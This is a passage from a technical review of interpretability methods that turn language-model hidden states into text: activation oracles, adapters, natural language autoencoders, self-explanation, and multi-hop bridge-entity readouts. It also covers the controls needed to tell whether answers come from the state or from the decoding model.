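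Both the quantity and the variety of the training data helped. Using Qwen3-8B, Karvonen and colleagues compared two training sets of 400,000 examples each, only one of which included the task of predicting nearby text. The set with this task gave better results on most measures, even though it had fewer labelled questions.

However, learning to predict nearby text also makes it easy for an oracle to answer questions about entities from its own knowledge. It can recover the name "Michael Jordan" from the states and then recall which sport he played. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) calls this *text inversion*. A correct answer found this way shows that the states identify Jordan, but not that they contain "basketball".

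### Vague answers, wrong guesses and later improvements

Karvonen and colleagues warned that their oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when confidence is low, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. Other researchers soon had trouble using them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that when a logic puzzle lacked essential information, the oracle couldn't identify what the model under study was confused about. It did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. But when the experimenters edited the earlier reasoning, the oracle's correct answers mostly repeated keywords near the position it was reading.

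The same paper reports that, on topics Chinese models censor, the oracle's answers came mainly from what it had learned in pretraining rather than from the hidden states. The paper recommends running an oracle with no hidden states as a control. It also reports that oracles worked on some tasks, including choosing among several plausible reasons for a change of approach, and describes the problems as fixable.

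Bauer and colleagues traced part of the problem to the LatentQA questions. Many ask about details of a complicated prompt that the hidden states may not contain, and training on them encourages guessing. They replaced these with questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which divided a model's written reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the later part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the earlier part, but plausibly answerable from the hidden states for that text. They also supplied states from five neighbouring layers, used the model's own writing for the text-prediction task, and doubled the strength of the inserted vectors.

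Together, these changes raised the score on their collection of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. A separate score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues still describe the gain in capability as marginal and report frequent hallucinations. When they trained oracles further on narrow tasks, the oracles never outperformed simple linear probes.

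Some of the earlier failures were due to the scoring. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a test of whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues instead compared how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" in each case, it ranked a flattering case above an honest one 83% of the time, so the states contained a usable signal that its answers did not show.

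*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that don't put specific concepts into words even though the state contains them. As with the projections, an attribute's absence from the output is poor evidence that the state lacks it. An oracle also has less information when it reads a subject state, which is a single vector, than when it reads many states. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to change course, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with a single state and 2.10 with the last 50.

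Repeating a question is an easy way to filter out guesses. In a test where the oracle had to find a secret word, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases passed the filter. The method is less useful for deciding where a well-known fact came from, because an oracle that recalls Jordan's sport from its own weights would answer "basketball" all ten times.

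### Small adapters in front of a frozen model

Fine-tuning changes the decoding model, so it is no longer an exact copy of the model under study. Pepper and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and train only the function $f$ that transforms a vector before patching. They call this function an adapter. Two of their designs are

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b \qquad\qquad f(h) = W h + b$$

The scalar version on the left multiplies the vector by one number $\alpha$ and adds a learned bias vector $b$. For Llama-3.1-8B, that makes 4,097 parameters. The full version on the right has a matrix $W$ and 16.8 million parameters. In both cases, training minimises

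$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q, f(h))\right]$$

where $q$ asks for the meaning of the placeholder and $y$ is a written description. The loss has the same form as before, but only the numbers in $f$ can change. Pepper and colleagues argue that this leaves less room for learning to write plausible descriptions that ignore the vector.

Their main test used the 49,637 Wikipedia topics on which plain patching had done poorly. It used the same "Tell me about [topic]" states, with the average state subtracted from each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied about 17 descriptions per topic as target answers.

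For topics left out of training, the full adapter identified the correct topic 93.7% of the time with the best of six vector lengths, compared with 1.3% for plain patching. Choosing the best length requires knowing the correct answer, so the adapter's 82.9% with a single length better reflects practical use. An oracle fine-tuned on the same topics reached 81.6%, so changing the decoding model's weights brought no advantage here.

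A test of whether a description names the prompt's topic doesn't measure whether the hidden state contains attributes that the prompt doesn't mention. For the prompt "Tell me about Michael Jordan", the description "Michael Jordan" would count as a success, even if the state didn't contain his sport.

Pepper and colleagues report that for the prompt "Tell me about propagating gradients back through a neural network", all five generated descriptions referred to backpropagation or automatic differentiation, terms that the prompt doesn't use. The adapter evidently recovers meaning as well as words. But "backpropagation" is another name for what the prompt describes, so the example doesn't show that the adapter can recover a further fact about an entity, such as Michael Jordan's connection to basketball. Pepper and colleagues also tested adapters on entities that a prompt describes without naming,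 whose names the adapter therefore couldn't copy.

The target descriptions add to the uncertainty. The instructions for Claude suggest describing the poet Heinrich Heine as "the author of Die Lorelei". An adapter trained on such examples learns to elicit facts about the topic that came from Claude, and the training doesn't check whether those facts are in the hidden state.

#### What the bias vector contributes

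Pepper and colleagues also trained adapters on labelled directions from sparse autoencoders. The learned bias $b$ accounted for about 85% of the improvement. With no adapter, the loss on held-out features was 4.834. Adjusting the length of the vector reduced it to 4.543, adding $b$ reduced it to 1.787, and the best adapter reached 1.619. By the same calculation, the bias accounts for about 80% of the improvement on the topic vectors.

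Because $b$ is identical for every input, it can't contain information about a particular entity. It mostly affects what kind of text the model writes. The model produced generic descriptions in the style of the training labels when Pepper and colleagues inserted $b$ without a vector. When they trained an adapter on labels in capital letters, the model's descriptions were also in capitals.

The bias $b$ accounts for 85% of the reduction in loss, but a description can lower the loss by having the right style, even if it names the wrong topic. On its own, $b$ would lead to much the same description for every topic and would almost never name the right one. The reduction in loss is therefore a poor measure of how much information an adapter reads from a state.

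Larger adapters can also memorise their examples. On the feature labels, the full adapter reached a loss of 0.64 on its training data but 1.743 on new features, only slightly better than the scalar version. It avoided this problem on the topics because those vectors vary mainly along about 200 directions, which leaves fewer ways to memorise them. An adapter that works on one kind of vector may not work on another, though simple adapters transferred better. A scalar adapter trained on feature labels identified 8.7% of the Wikipedia topics, and one with an added low-rank matrix identified only 0.8%, while a scalar adapter trained on topics identified 79.4%.

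#### From 7 to 72 billion parameters

Larger models might do better only because they contain more information about the topics. To account for this, Pepper and colleagues prompted each model to describe every topic without using its name, as in the game Taboo, and scored these descriptions in the same way. They treat the resulting score as an upper limit on what an adapter could extract.

One study compared four Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, training one adapter per model on states from the middle half of its layers. The ceiling stopped rising at an intermediate model size, but the adapters kept improving, so the gap between the two narrowed. Plain patching placed the correct topic among the 100 closest less than 2% of the time at every size.

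This is reasonable evidence that the improvement isn't due only to greater knowledge of the topics. The ceiling isn't strict, though, because an adapter's description is allowed to contain the topic's name and the Taboo description isn't. A larger model also has different hidden states and writes better, and the comparison can't separate these effects. The trend also didn't hold on every measure. At each model's best single layer, the 32-billion-parameter model identified 32.3% of topics, compared with 39.9% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

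### Descriptions that must rebuild the state

A description can also be judged by whether another model can use it to rebuild the original vector. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used this idea to train descriptions of hidden states in Anthropic's Claude models. A describer $D$ turns a state $h$ into a text $z$, and a reconstructor $R$ turns the text back into a vector. Training minimises

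$$\mathcal{L}(D,R) = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

This is the average squared distance between the original state and the one rebuilt from the text alone. To make it easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

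where $\bar{h}$ is the average state. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original state from the text. The describer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of a state, and those that allow a closer reconstruction receive a higher reward. Training then makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely.

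The objective doesn't require $z$ to be readable. Both models started as copies of the model under study, and the describer at first wrote nonsense because it had never received such vectors as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore fine-tuned both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the source texts. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning then raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the describer's earlier behaviour helped keep the text readable.

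The summaries also influence what the describer writes. Claude was instructed to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of the text, without access to that model's hidden states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The later training can correct wrong guesses only if they make the reconstruction worse.

#### Measuring how informative the descriptions are

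Better reconstruction might not make descriptions more useful to a reader, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested usefulness separately. They designed five tests in which they knew what information a state should contain. In one kind, the description had to reveal a user's gender or occupation, which a reader could infer from the conversation. For three Claude models, scores rose as reconstruction improved, though some gains were small. On a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose only from 83% to 86% during training.

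These results support the claim that training for reconstruction produces more informative descriptions. They don't show that the method beats simpler ones, because a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five tests. They also don't show whether the descriptions report facts the model recalls about an entity, since the answers were in the context.

Another experiment tested whether a description captured information that influenced the model's output. The description of Claude's state at the end of a couplet's first line suggested a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the original state. In about half of the attempts, Claude then wrote a line ending in "mouse" or "house". This is evidence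 that Claude's state contained the information in the edited part of the description and that Claude used it, but the experiment didn't test the rest of the description.

### Good reconstructions with false details

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean history, one description falsely stated that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a historical record. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names, quotations and other details, and most false claims were related to the subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading descriptions for their themes. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved.

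A description can get a fact wrong and still lead to an FVE within the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first is 3 for Michael Jordan, and the second is 1 for basketball or −1 for baseball. Jordan's state is then (3, 1). Let the average state be (0, 0). If the description wrongly gives his sport as baseball, the reconstructor might return (3, −1). The squared error is 4, compared with 10 for guessing the average, so the FVE for this state is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

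A text can allow a perfect reconstruction and still describe the state wrongly. For example, if the describer wrote "baseball" for every basketball player, the reconstructor could learn to turn "baseball" into the direction for basketball. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general point that reconstruction tests whether a text is sufficient to identify a state.

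Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the describer wasn't hiding information in odd wording or punctuation. It is weaker evidence against a consistent factual error, because a description that wrongly mentioned baseball would still mention it after translation. However, the describer started from sensible summaries, so it is unlikely to have systematically swapped two common words.

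Some evidence also suggests that identifying a state and describing it well are different abilities. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system by Chalnev. The system's descriptions picked out the correct state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same states better than the describer did.

A description can leave out an attribute for a related reason. The reconstructor consists of the early and middle layers of a language model, which add attributes to a name. If the description includes "Michael Jordan", the reconstructor may restore the "basketball" part of the state even if the description omits his sport. Training then gives the describer little reward for mentioning it.

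#### Checking individual claims

One way to check a claim is to delete it from the description and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. On average, deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but the results for individual passages were noisy, so this is only a weak check on any single claim. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. For both checks, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could verify only claims about the input text. It is harder to check whether a state contains a fact that the text doesn't mention.

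*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step system meant to reduce invented details. The system first reconstructs the source text from a hidden state, and a separate frozen model then answers questions about that text. A researcher can read the reconstructed text to see what the answer was based on. For a subject state, however, that text might be little more than "Michael Jordan", and the frozen model could supply his sport from its own weights.

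Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their describers on the LatentQA data to turn them into oracles, and found that simple changes to a question's wording changed the scores by up to 10%. The oracles also confidently invented answers. The researchers give more weight to what a describer mentions without prompting, because a question gives it a cue for building a plausible answer. An unprompted mention of basketball would be better evidence than a "yes" to "Did this person play basketball?", though the describer could still have inferred it from Jordan's name.

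The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and each description is about 500 tokens long. Pretraining an oracle to reproduce the preceding text took less compute and often worked about as well as starting from a trained describer.

### Models explaining themselves and each other

Since every decoding model brings its own knowledge, it matters which model does the explaining. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025, tested whether a model can learn to explain its own internal workings better than other models can. They train an explainer to minimise

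$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p\big(E = T(M,q) \mid q\big)\right]$$

where $M$ is the model under study, $q$ is a question about it, and $T(M,q)$ is the answer that an interpretability experiment gives. The explainer learns to predict that answer as text, $E$.

Some questions are about which inputs activate a direction in the hidden states. Others are about how the output would change if a researcher replaced a state in "Paris is the capital of" with one from "Rome is the capital of", or about what would happen if some of the input were missing. The target answers to all these questions come from experiments on the model. This is an advantage over the topic descriptions, which came from what Claude knew about the topics.

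Li and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B most closely. They trained explainers on labelled sparse-autoencoder features, then tested them on new features, full hidden states, and differences between the hidden states from pairs of factual prompts. In the table, the feature scores measure how well a description agrees with an existing label, while the other scores measure how well a description predicts where the vector is active in text. All scores are out of 100.

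| Explainer | New features | Full states | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random initial projection | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pretrained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained SelfIE, best of five lengths | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

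The 8-billion-parameter model explained its own states better than the more capable 70-billion-parameter model did. A decoding model's general knowledge therefore can't account for all of its success. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged access, a model's ability to use its own internals in ways that another model can't.

Part of this advantage seems to come from shared coordinates. The larger model needs a projection to convert the smaller model's vectors to its own size, and pretraining that projection to align the two models' states raised the larger model's score on full states from 12.6 to 33.8. Better alignment might reduce the advantage further. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, whose states are presumably very similar to the original's, did almost as well as the original.

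With 0.8% of the training examples, self-explanation also matched the method of copying the most similar feature's label. But training helped only modestly for full states, which resemble subject states more closely than isolated features do. The trained model scored 49.7 and untrained SelfIE scored 43.3, although the SelfIE figure uses the best of five vector lengths.

These results favour reading a subject state with the same model or a close relative. For facts about entities, the disadvantage is that such a decoding model has learned nearly the same facts as the model under study and can produce them once it has identified the name.

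## Reading an entity that the prompt describes but does not name

When a readout produces the name "Michael Jordan", it may only be recovering a name that was in the prompt. Two-step prompts rule this out. In "The author of The Republic was born in the city of", the model can find the answer by identifying the author as Plato, then recalling his birthplace, Athens. Plato's name appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a readout that produces it can't have copied it. The link between Plato and The Republic must have come from the weights of the model under study or the decoding model.

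Plato is called the *bridge entity* because he connects two facts, (The Republic, author, Plato) and (Plato, birthplace, Athens). Researchers usually look for him in the hidden state at "Republic", the first token that can draw on the whole description. A model could also answer "Athens" without using Plato, because texts about The Republic often mention the city. Finding Plato in the state therefore doesn't show that the model used him to reach its answer.

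### Tracking the entity with the logit lens

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, built TwoHopFact, a dataset of 45,595 two-step prompts. The prompts cover 52 combinations of relations, such as the mother of a song's singer. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They applied the logit lens at the end of the description and recorded the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name, which they call the entity recall score.

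A high score could just mean that the name is common. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each prompt's score with the score for an altered prompt that no longer describes the bridge entity. In the Stevie Wonder example, they changed either the song (to "Thriller") or the relation (to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the score were unrelated to the bridge entity, the original prompt would score higher half the time. When the song or other starting entity changed, the original scored higher in 71% of cases at the best layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, and in 78% for the 70-billion version. When the relation changed, the figures were 63% and 76%.

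Changing the relation is the better control, because both prompts then mention "Superstition". A mere association between the song and Stevie Wonder would raise the score for his name in both. However, phrases such as "a plagiarist of" are unusual, which could affect the score. The 71% figure also comes from the model's last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's next-word prediction. The 63% figure comes from layer 20 of 32 and is better evidence of an intermediate step.

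To test whether the model uses the bridge entity, Yang and colleagues compared its output on the two-step prompt with its output on "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If $p_2$ and $p_1$ are the two next-token distributions, their consistency score is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v p_1(v)\log p_2(v) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v p_2(v)\log p_1(v)$$

The score tends to be higher when the distributions are more alike. It doesn't require a correct answer, so it also works when the model is wrong about Stevie Wonder's mother. They then moved the hidden state $h$ in the direction that most increases the entity recall score $R$:

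$$\hat{h}(\alpha) = h + \alpha\,\nabla_h R(h)$$

If $C$ rises as $\alpha$ increases from zero, strengthening "Stevie" makes the model answer more as it would if the prompt had named him. This happened for 64% of prompts at the best layer of the smallest model and 61% for the largest, compared with 50% for a model with random weights. Larger models were therefore better at identifying the bridge entity but no better at using it. The test counts only whether $C$ rises, not by how much.

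Both tests succeeded for up to 46% of prompts in the smallest model when the starting entity changed. Two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time, which suggests that the combined figure adds little to the separate ones. This comparison is rough because the best rates come from slightly different layers. Yang and colleagues instead compare the 46% with 25%, the rate for two independent coin flips. Results also varied widely between types of question. For questions about the president of the country with a given national anthem, strengthening the bridge entity improved consistency more than 80% of the time in all three models.

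### Finding the entity by patching

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used patching to find where the bridge entity appears. One of their 82,020 questions is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for which the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they removed questions that a model still answered correctly without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). They then studied the questions the model answered correctly and those it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

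They took the hidden state at "Imagine" from every layer, patched it into every layer of the description prompt that Ghandeharioun and colleagues had used for names, and generated three texts for each pair of layers. Across six models, they found the bridge entity for 41–78% of the questions, usually in early layers. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 7.7 on average when the model answered correctly. The final answer first appeared at layer 16.9 on average, at the last token of the prompt.

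The bridge entity was often readable even when the model's answer was wrong. In LLaMA 2 13B, patching found it for 49% of the correctly answered questions and 48% of the others. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes identifies the entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer store the second fact. The results only partly support this, because on average the entity appeared later for wrong answers in four of the six models, including LLaMA 3 8B (layer 11.9, versus 8.9 for correct answers), but slightly earlier in the other two.

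They tested the idea more directly with *back-patching*, which reruns the same prompt and copies a state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position, so that the earlier layers can process it again. For 32–66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model offers 496 such choices for each position, so these figures show what back-patching could achieve if someone already knew which layers to use. They don't show that the bridge entity was responsible, because back-patching copies everything else in the state too.

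Ghandeharioun and colleagues had tried a related correction on 46 questions, using Vicuna 13B. For example, they took the hidden state at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and inserted it at the end of "The current CEO of". Accuracy rose from about 20% to 50%, again counting a question as correct if any pair of layers gave the right answer. Evidently, the state could sometimes replace a name such as "Microsoft".

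A state that leads a model to output an entity may not work as an input for the next step. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) inserted the state from the end of the first step where the second step takes the bridge entity as input, and the model completely failed on two-step questions outside its training distribution.

*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) studies transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. Facts stored in those layers are available again on each pass, so a looped transformer should suffer less from running out of useful layers. Training rewarded only the final answer, but trained probes could still read the intermediate entities. With each additional loop, the probes could read entities further along the chain, and the model could answer longer questions. The two patterns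 were similar, which is consistent with the model working through the entities in order but doesn't by itself show that it uses them.

### Longer questions and the order of the steps

In two-step questions, the bridge entity usually becomes readable before the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports this order with the logit lens. By layer 5, the bridge entity had a high probability at the token for the first relation. The final answer's probability rose only after that, at the token for the second relation.

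Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that this order can reverse in longer questions. They patched states from GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. For four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, at the last token of the prompt, and the first bridge entity only at layer 5.6, at the last token of the subject's name. Liu and colleagues conclude that models can recall likely answers from the context without first working out every intermediate entity.

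The first successful layer is a fragile measure because one accidental match in an early layer can lower it. Liu and colleagues warn that texts generated from early layers are noisy and can mention the right entity by chance. They therefore filtered the texts by similarity, and the reversal in Llama 3's four-step questions remained. This reversal is reasonable evidence against a strict order of steps, but the exact layer numbers are less reliable.

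### Adapters and probes on 500 questions

Pepper and colleagues tested whether an adapter trained to put other hidden states into words could also reveal bridge entities. They selected TwoHopFact questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly without writing any intermediate reasoning, and whose bridge entity it could name when asked directly. They sampled 500 of the 5,546 questions that qualified, which were about 12% of the dataset.

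For each question, they read 20 token positions at all 32 layers and generated 10 texts from each state. They counted a question as a success if any text contained the bridge entity's name or an alias. The adapter trained on Wikipedia topics succeeded on 455 questions (91.0%), compared with 282 (56.4%) for untrained SelfIE. An adapter trained on sparse-autoencoder labels reached 66.4%. Many of its texts described the current token instead of the bridge entity, perhaps because many of its training labels were about individual tokens.

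Pepper and colleagues also trained a linear probe for each layer. Each probe turned a hidden state into a text embedding (a vector that represents the meaning of a text) and then selected an entity from a fixed set. At the best layer for each method, the adapter found the bridge entity for 73.0% of questions and the probes for 67.0%. Over all layers and positions, the figures were 91.0% for the adapter and 85.6% for the probes.

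The adapter's lead at the best layer is 30 of the 500 questions. This is encouraging for a method that can write any name, but it doesn't show that adapters beat probes in general, because these probes had to predict a general-purpose embedding. A classifier trained directly to identify authors from descriptions of their books might do better, though it would work only for authors in its training set.

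### What 91% means

The adapter's pooled figure of 91.0% counts a question as a success if at least one of its 32 × 20 × 10 = 6,400 texts named the bridge entity. Among questions for which both SelfIE versions succeeded, only 4.26% of the trained adapter's texts named the entity, or about 270 per question, compared with 0.38%, or about 24, for untrained SelfIE. Someone who didn't already know that the answer was Plato would have to pick his name out of thousands of texts, most of which don't mention him.

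With so many attempts, even rare accidents can matter, as in Ghandeharioun and colleagues' search over target layers. If each text has a probability $p$ of naming the entity by accident, and the texts are independent, the chance of at least one match is

$$1 - (1-p)^{6400}$$

An accidental rate of 0.01% would give a match for 47% of questions, and 0.038% would give one for 91%. The real texts aren't independent, so the same rates would produce fewer successes. The average of 4.26% is also far above these rates. Pure accident is therefore unlikely to explain most of the adapter's successes, but informed guesses could produce matches much more often. A text about ancient Greek philosophy might mention Plato even if the state contained only the general topic.

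A fair baseline would apply the same rule to a wrong entity of the same kind. For the question about The Republic, an experimenter could search the same 6,400 texts for Aristotle or for the author in another question. Finding the right author for 91% of questions would be much less impressive if the search also found the chosen wrong author for 60% of them than if it did so for 5%. The wrong entity should also be about as famous as the right one and have a similar number of aliases, because famous entities and those with many aliases are easier to match by accident.

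*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a control of this type. It uses several fine-tuned models, each with its own correct word, and measures how often descriptions of one model contain the other models' words. Wrong words were generally rare, but in one set of tests "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different correct word. A high success rate for "book" would therefore have been misleading.

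An adapter can also produce descriptions that don't come from the hidden state it is given. When Pepper and colleagues gave a Wikipedia-trained adapter a vector of zeros, the Llama model wrote "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". Other samples mentioned Turgenev and Soviet filmmakers. If the bridge entity were Turgenev, some matches could come from the adapter's bias vector alone. Repeating the full search with a vector of zeros would show how many questions this affects.

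The token positions before the description is complete could have served as another control. In the example, a readout shouldn't produce Plato before the model has reached "Republic". But Pepper and colleagues aligned their results by setting position 0 at the first position where more than 0.1% of the texts from either method named the entity. With 320 texts per method at each position, a single match exceeds that threshold, so the positions before 0 look empty by definition, whether or not accidental matches occur.

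### Plato or "the author of The Republic"

Even a readout that reliably named the right author wouldn't show that the state contained Plato. As in text inversion, the decoding model might recover only the description "the author of The Republic" and supply the name itself. Pepper and colleagues' decoding model could certainly have supplied the name, because they kept only questions for which it could name the bridge entity. Biran and colleagues' selection has the same effect.

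This objection applies less to the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers. Yang and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence that the state itself contains some information about the bridge entity, though they cover only the first token of its name. The linear probes also can't recall an author from a title, as a language model can. However, "Plato" and "The Republic" probably have similar text embeddings, so a probe that detected only the book could still select its author.

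The presence of Plato in the state also doesn't show that the model used him to answer "Athens". Biran and colleagues removed questions that the model could answer through a shortcut, but Pepper and colleagues didn't describe doing so. Biran and colleagues also tested the flow of information by blocking attention from the end of the description to the end of the prompt, which often changed the answer. But this blocks everything the state contains, including the book's title and any direct link to Athens. A more specific test would replace only the part of the state that represents Plato with the part for another author, and check whether the model then gives that author's birthplace. Zahedi and colleagues used this design in their successful swaps between US states.

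## Controlled tests of whether the answer comes from the patched state or the decoding model

A decoding model that can name Plato from "the author of The Republic" can also name Michael Jordan's sport from his name, so if it answers "basketball", that doesn't show that the hidden state at "Jordan" contained his sport. To find out where the answer came from, researchers have to control what each model knows. The clearest experiments do this with facts about invented people.

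### Right answers from a state that lacks the attribute

The decoding model can give the right answer by recalling it, even when the patched state lacks the attribute. A model can also guess from the name. For example, a model that has never encountered a Mohammad Aziz might guess that he comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. A method that generates many texts and counts any match can also succeed by luck. Each possibility needs its own control.

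| How the answer could arise | Control that excludes or measures it |
|---|---|
| The state identifies the person and the decoding model recalls the fact | Use facts that only the model under study has learned |
| The name suggests a likely answer | Shuffle the attributes among the people |
| One of many outputs is right by luck | Give a model without the state the same number of attempts |

If an answer passes all three controls, the state must have contributed more than the entity's name. Before running them, a researcher can give the decoding model the source text in place of the state. If the model answers equally well from the text, the test can't show that the state held anything beyond it.

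### Answering from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this check on the six relations used in earlier studies of patching and LatentQA. For plain patching, they inserted one hidden state at each layer of the decoding model in turn. They also gave the hidden states of all the tokens to a decoder trained on the LatentQA data. The baseline was an ordinary copy of the model that received only the source text followed by the question. They counted a response as correct if the answer appeared in its first 20 tokens.

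With Llama 3.1 8B, the text-only baseline and the trained decoder both averaged 64%, and plain patching averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 68%, the trained decoder 61% and plain patching 27%. The patching figure is unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the same Llama test with the computations in a different order, it rose to 49%, still well below the baseline.

These results show that a high score on the six relations isn't evidence that a method reads facts from hidden states, though the states may still contain the facts. The text-only model is a copy of the model under study, so when given "Michael Jordan" it computes its own subject state and answers from that. If that state contains "basketball", both methods should give the same answer and therefore tie.

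Bauer and colleagues make a similar point about Activation Oracles. They trained a model on the oracle's tasks but gave it the preceding text instead of the states, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence. They also note that the text-only model could compute the same states internally, and that an oracle would still be useful for testing whether a particular vector contains some information.

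The same control has given discouraging results outside factual recall. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) has a predictor forecast how a model's behaviour would change if a researcher altered its input. The predictor sees the transcript and can query an Activation Oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. According to *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), these tools added nothing to what the predictor could learn from the model's written reasoning.

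### Rebuilding the text from the states

The text may be enough to answer the question, but a decoding model that receives only hidden states must first recover the text from them. To test whether models can do this, Li and colleagues used 8.8 million web passages to train separate models to reconstruct a text from its hidden states at layer 15. They scored the reconstructions with BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences and reaches 100 when two texts are identical.

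With the states of all the tokens, the reconstructions scored 95. With a single state, the better of two reconstruction models scored only 13. It kept the form of a sentence but often changed the names, so "is the sister of Percy Snow and Eric Snow" became "is the sister of Michael Swan and Joe Swan".

An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text, without the states. When the reconstruction used all the states, accuracy averaged 64%, the same as with the original text. The trained decoder averaged 61% when it read the same layer. Text inversion could therefore account for nearly all of the trained decoder's success, though the decoder did slightly better on athletes' sports (83% against 76%) and positions (68% against 58%). It may have read extra information from the states, but it had also learned to answer briefly, which helps when only the first 20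 tokens count.

The argument is weaker for a single state. Answers based on text reconstructed from one vector were about 31% accurate. Plain patching reached 38% with one attempt per target layer, but only about 10% with a single target layer. So the reconstructed text gives higher accuracy than patching when each gets one attempt, but it doesn't account for all the correct answers that patching gets with many.

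Reconstructed text may not be a clean control either, because it can contain information that the original text didn't state. In one case, a reconstruction model replaced Pizza Hut Park, a soccer stadium in Texas, with the Emirates Stadium, a soccer stadium in London. The sport stayed the same even though the name was lost, which suggests that the vector carried an attribute of the stadium. This is only one example, and the other reconstruction model replaced the stadium with a basketball arena. Li and colleagues think such information is unlikely to affect their results, because they trained the reconstruction models to reproduce the text exactly.

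Later work suggests that rebuilding the source text from a state can support better answers than questioning the state directly. Zhao and colleagues tested a system that rebuilds the text and then has a separate model answer questions about it. On states from Llama 3.1 8B, their system scored 61%, compared with 49% for the best decoder that answers questions directly from a state, 42% for an Activation Oracle and 3% for plain patching. The questions were about the content of passages of up to 64 tokens, so the test favours methods that recover text. It doesn't measure whether a state contains facts that aren't in the passage.

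### Facts about invented people

To test for such facts, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They generated 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person and fine-tuned the model under study on these texts. They didn't train the decoding model on them, so it couldn't recall the facts.

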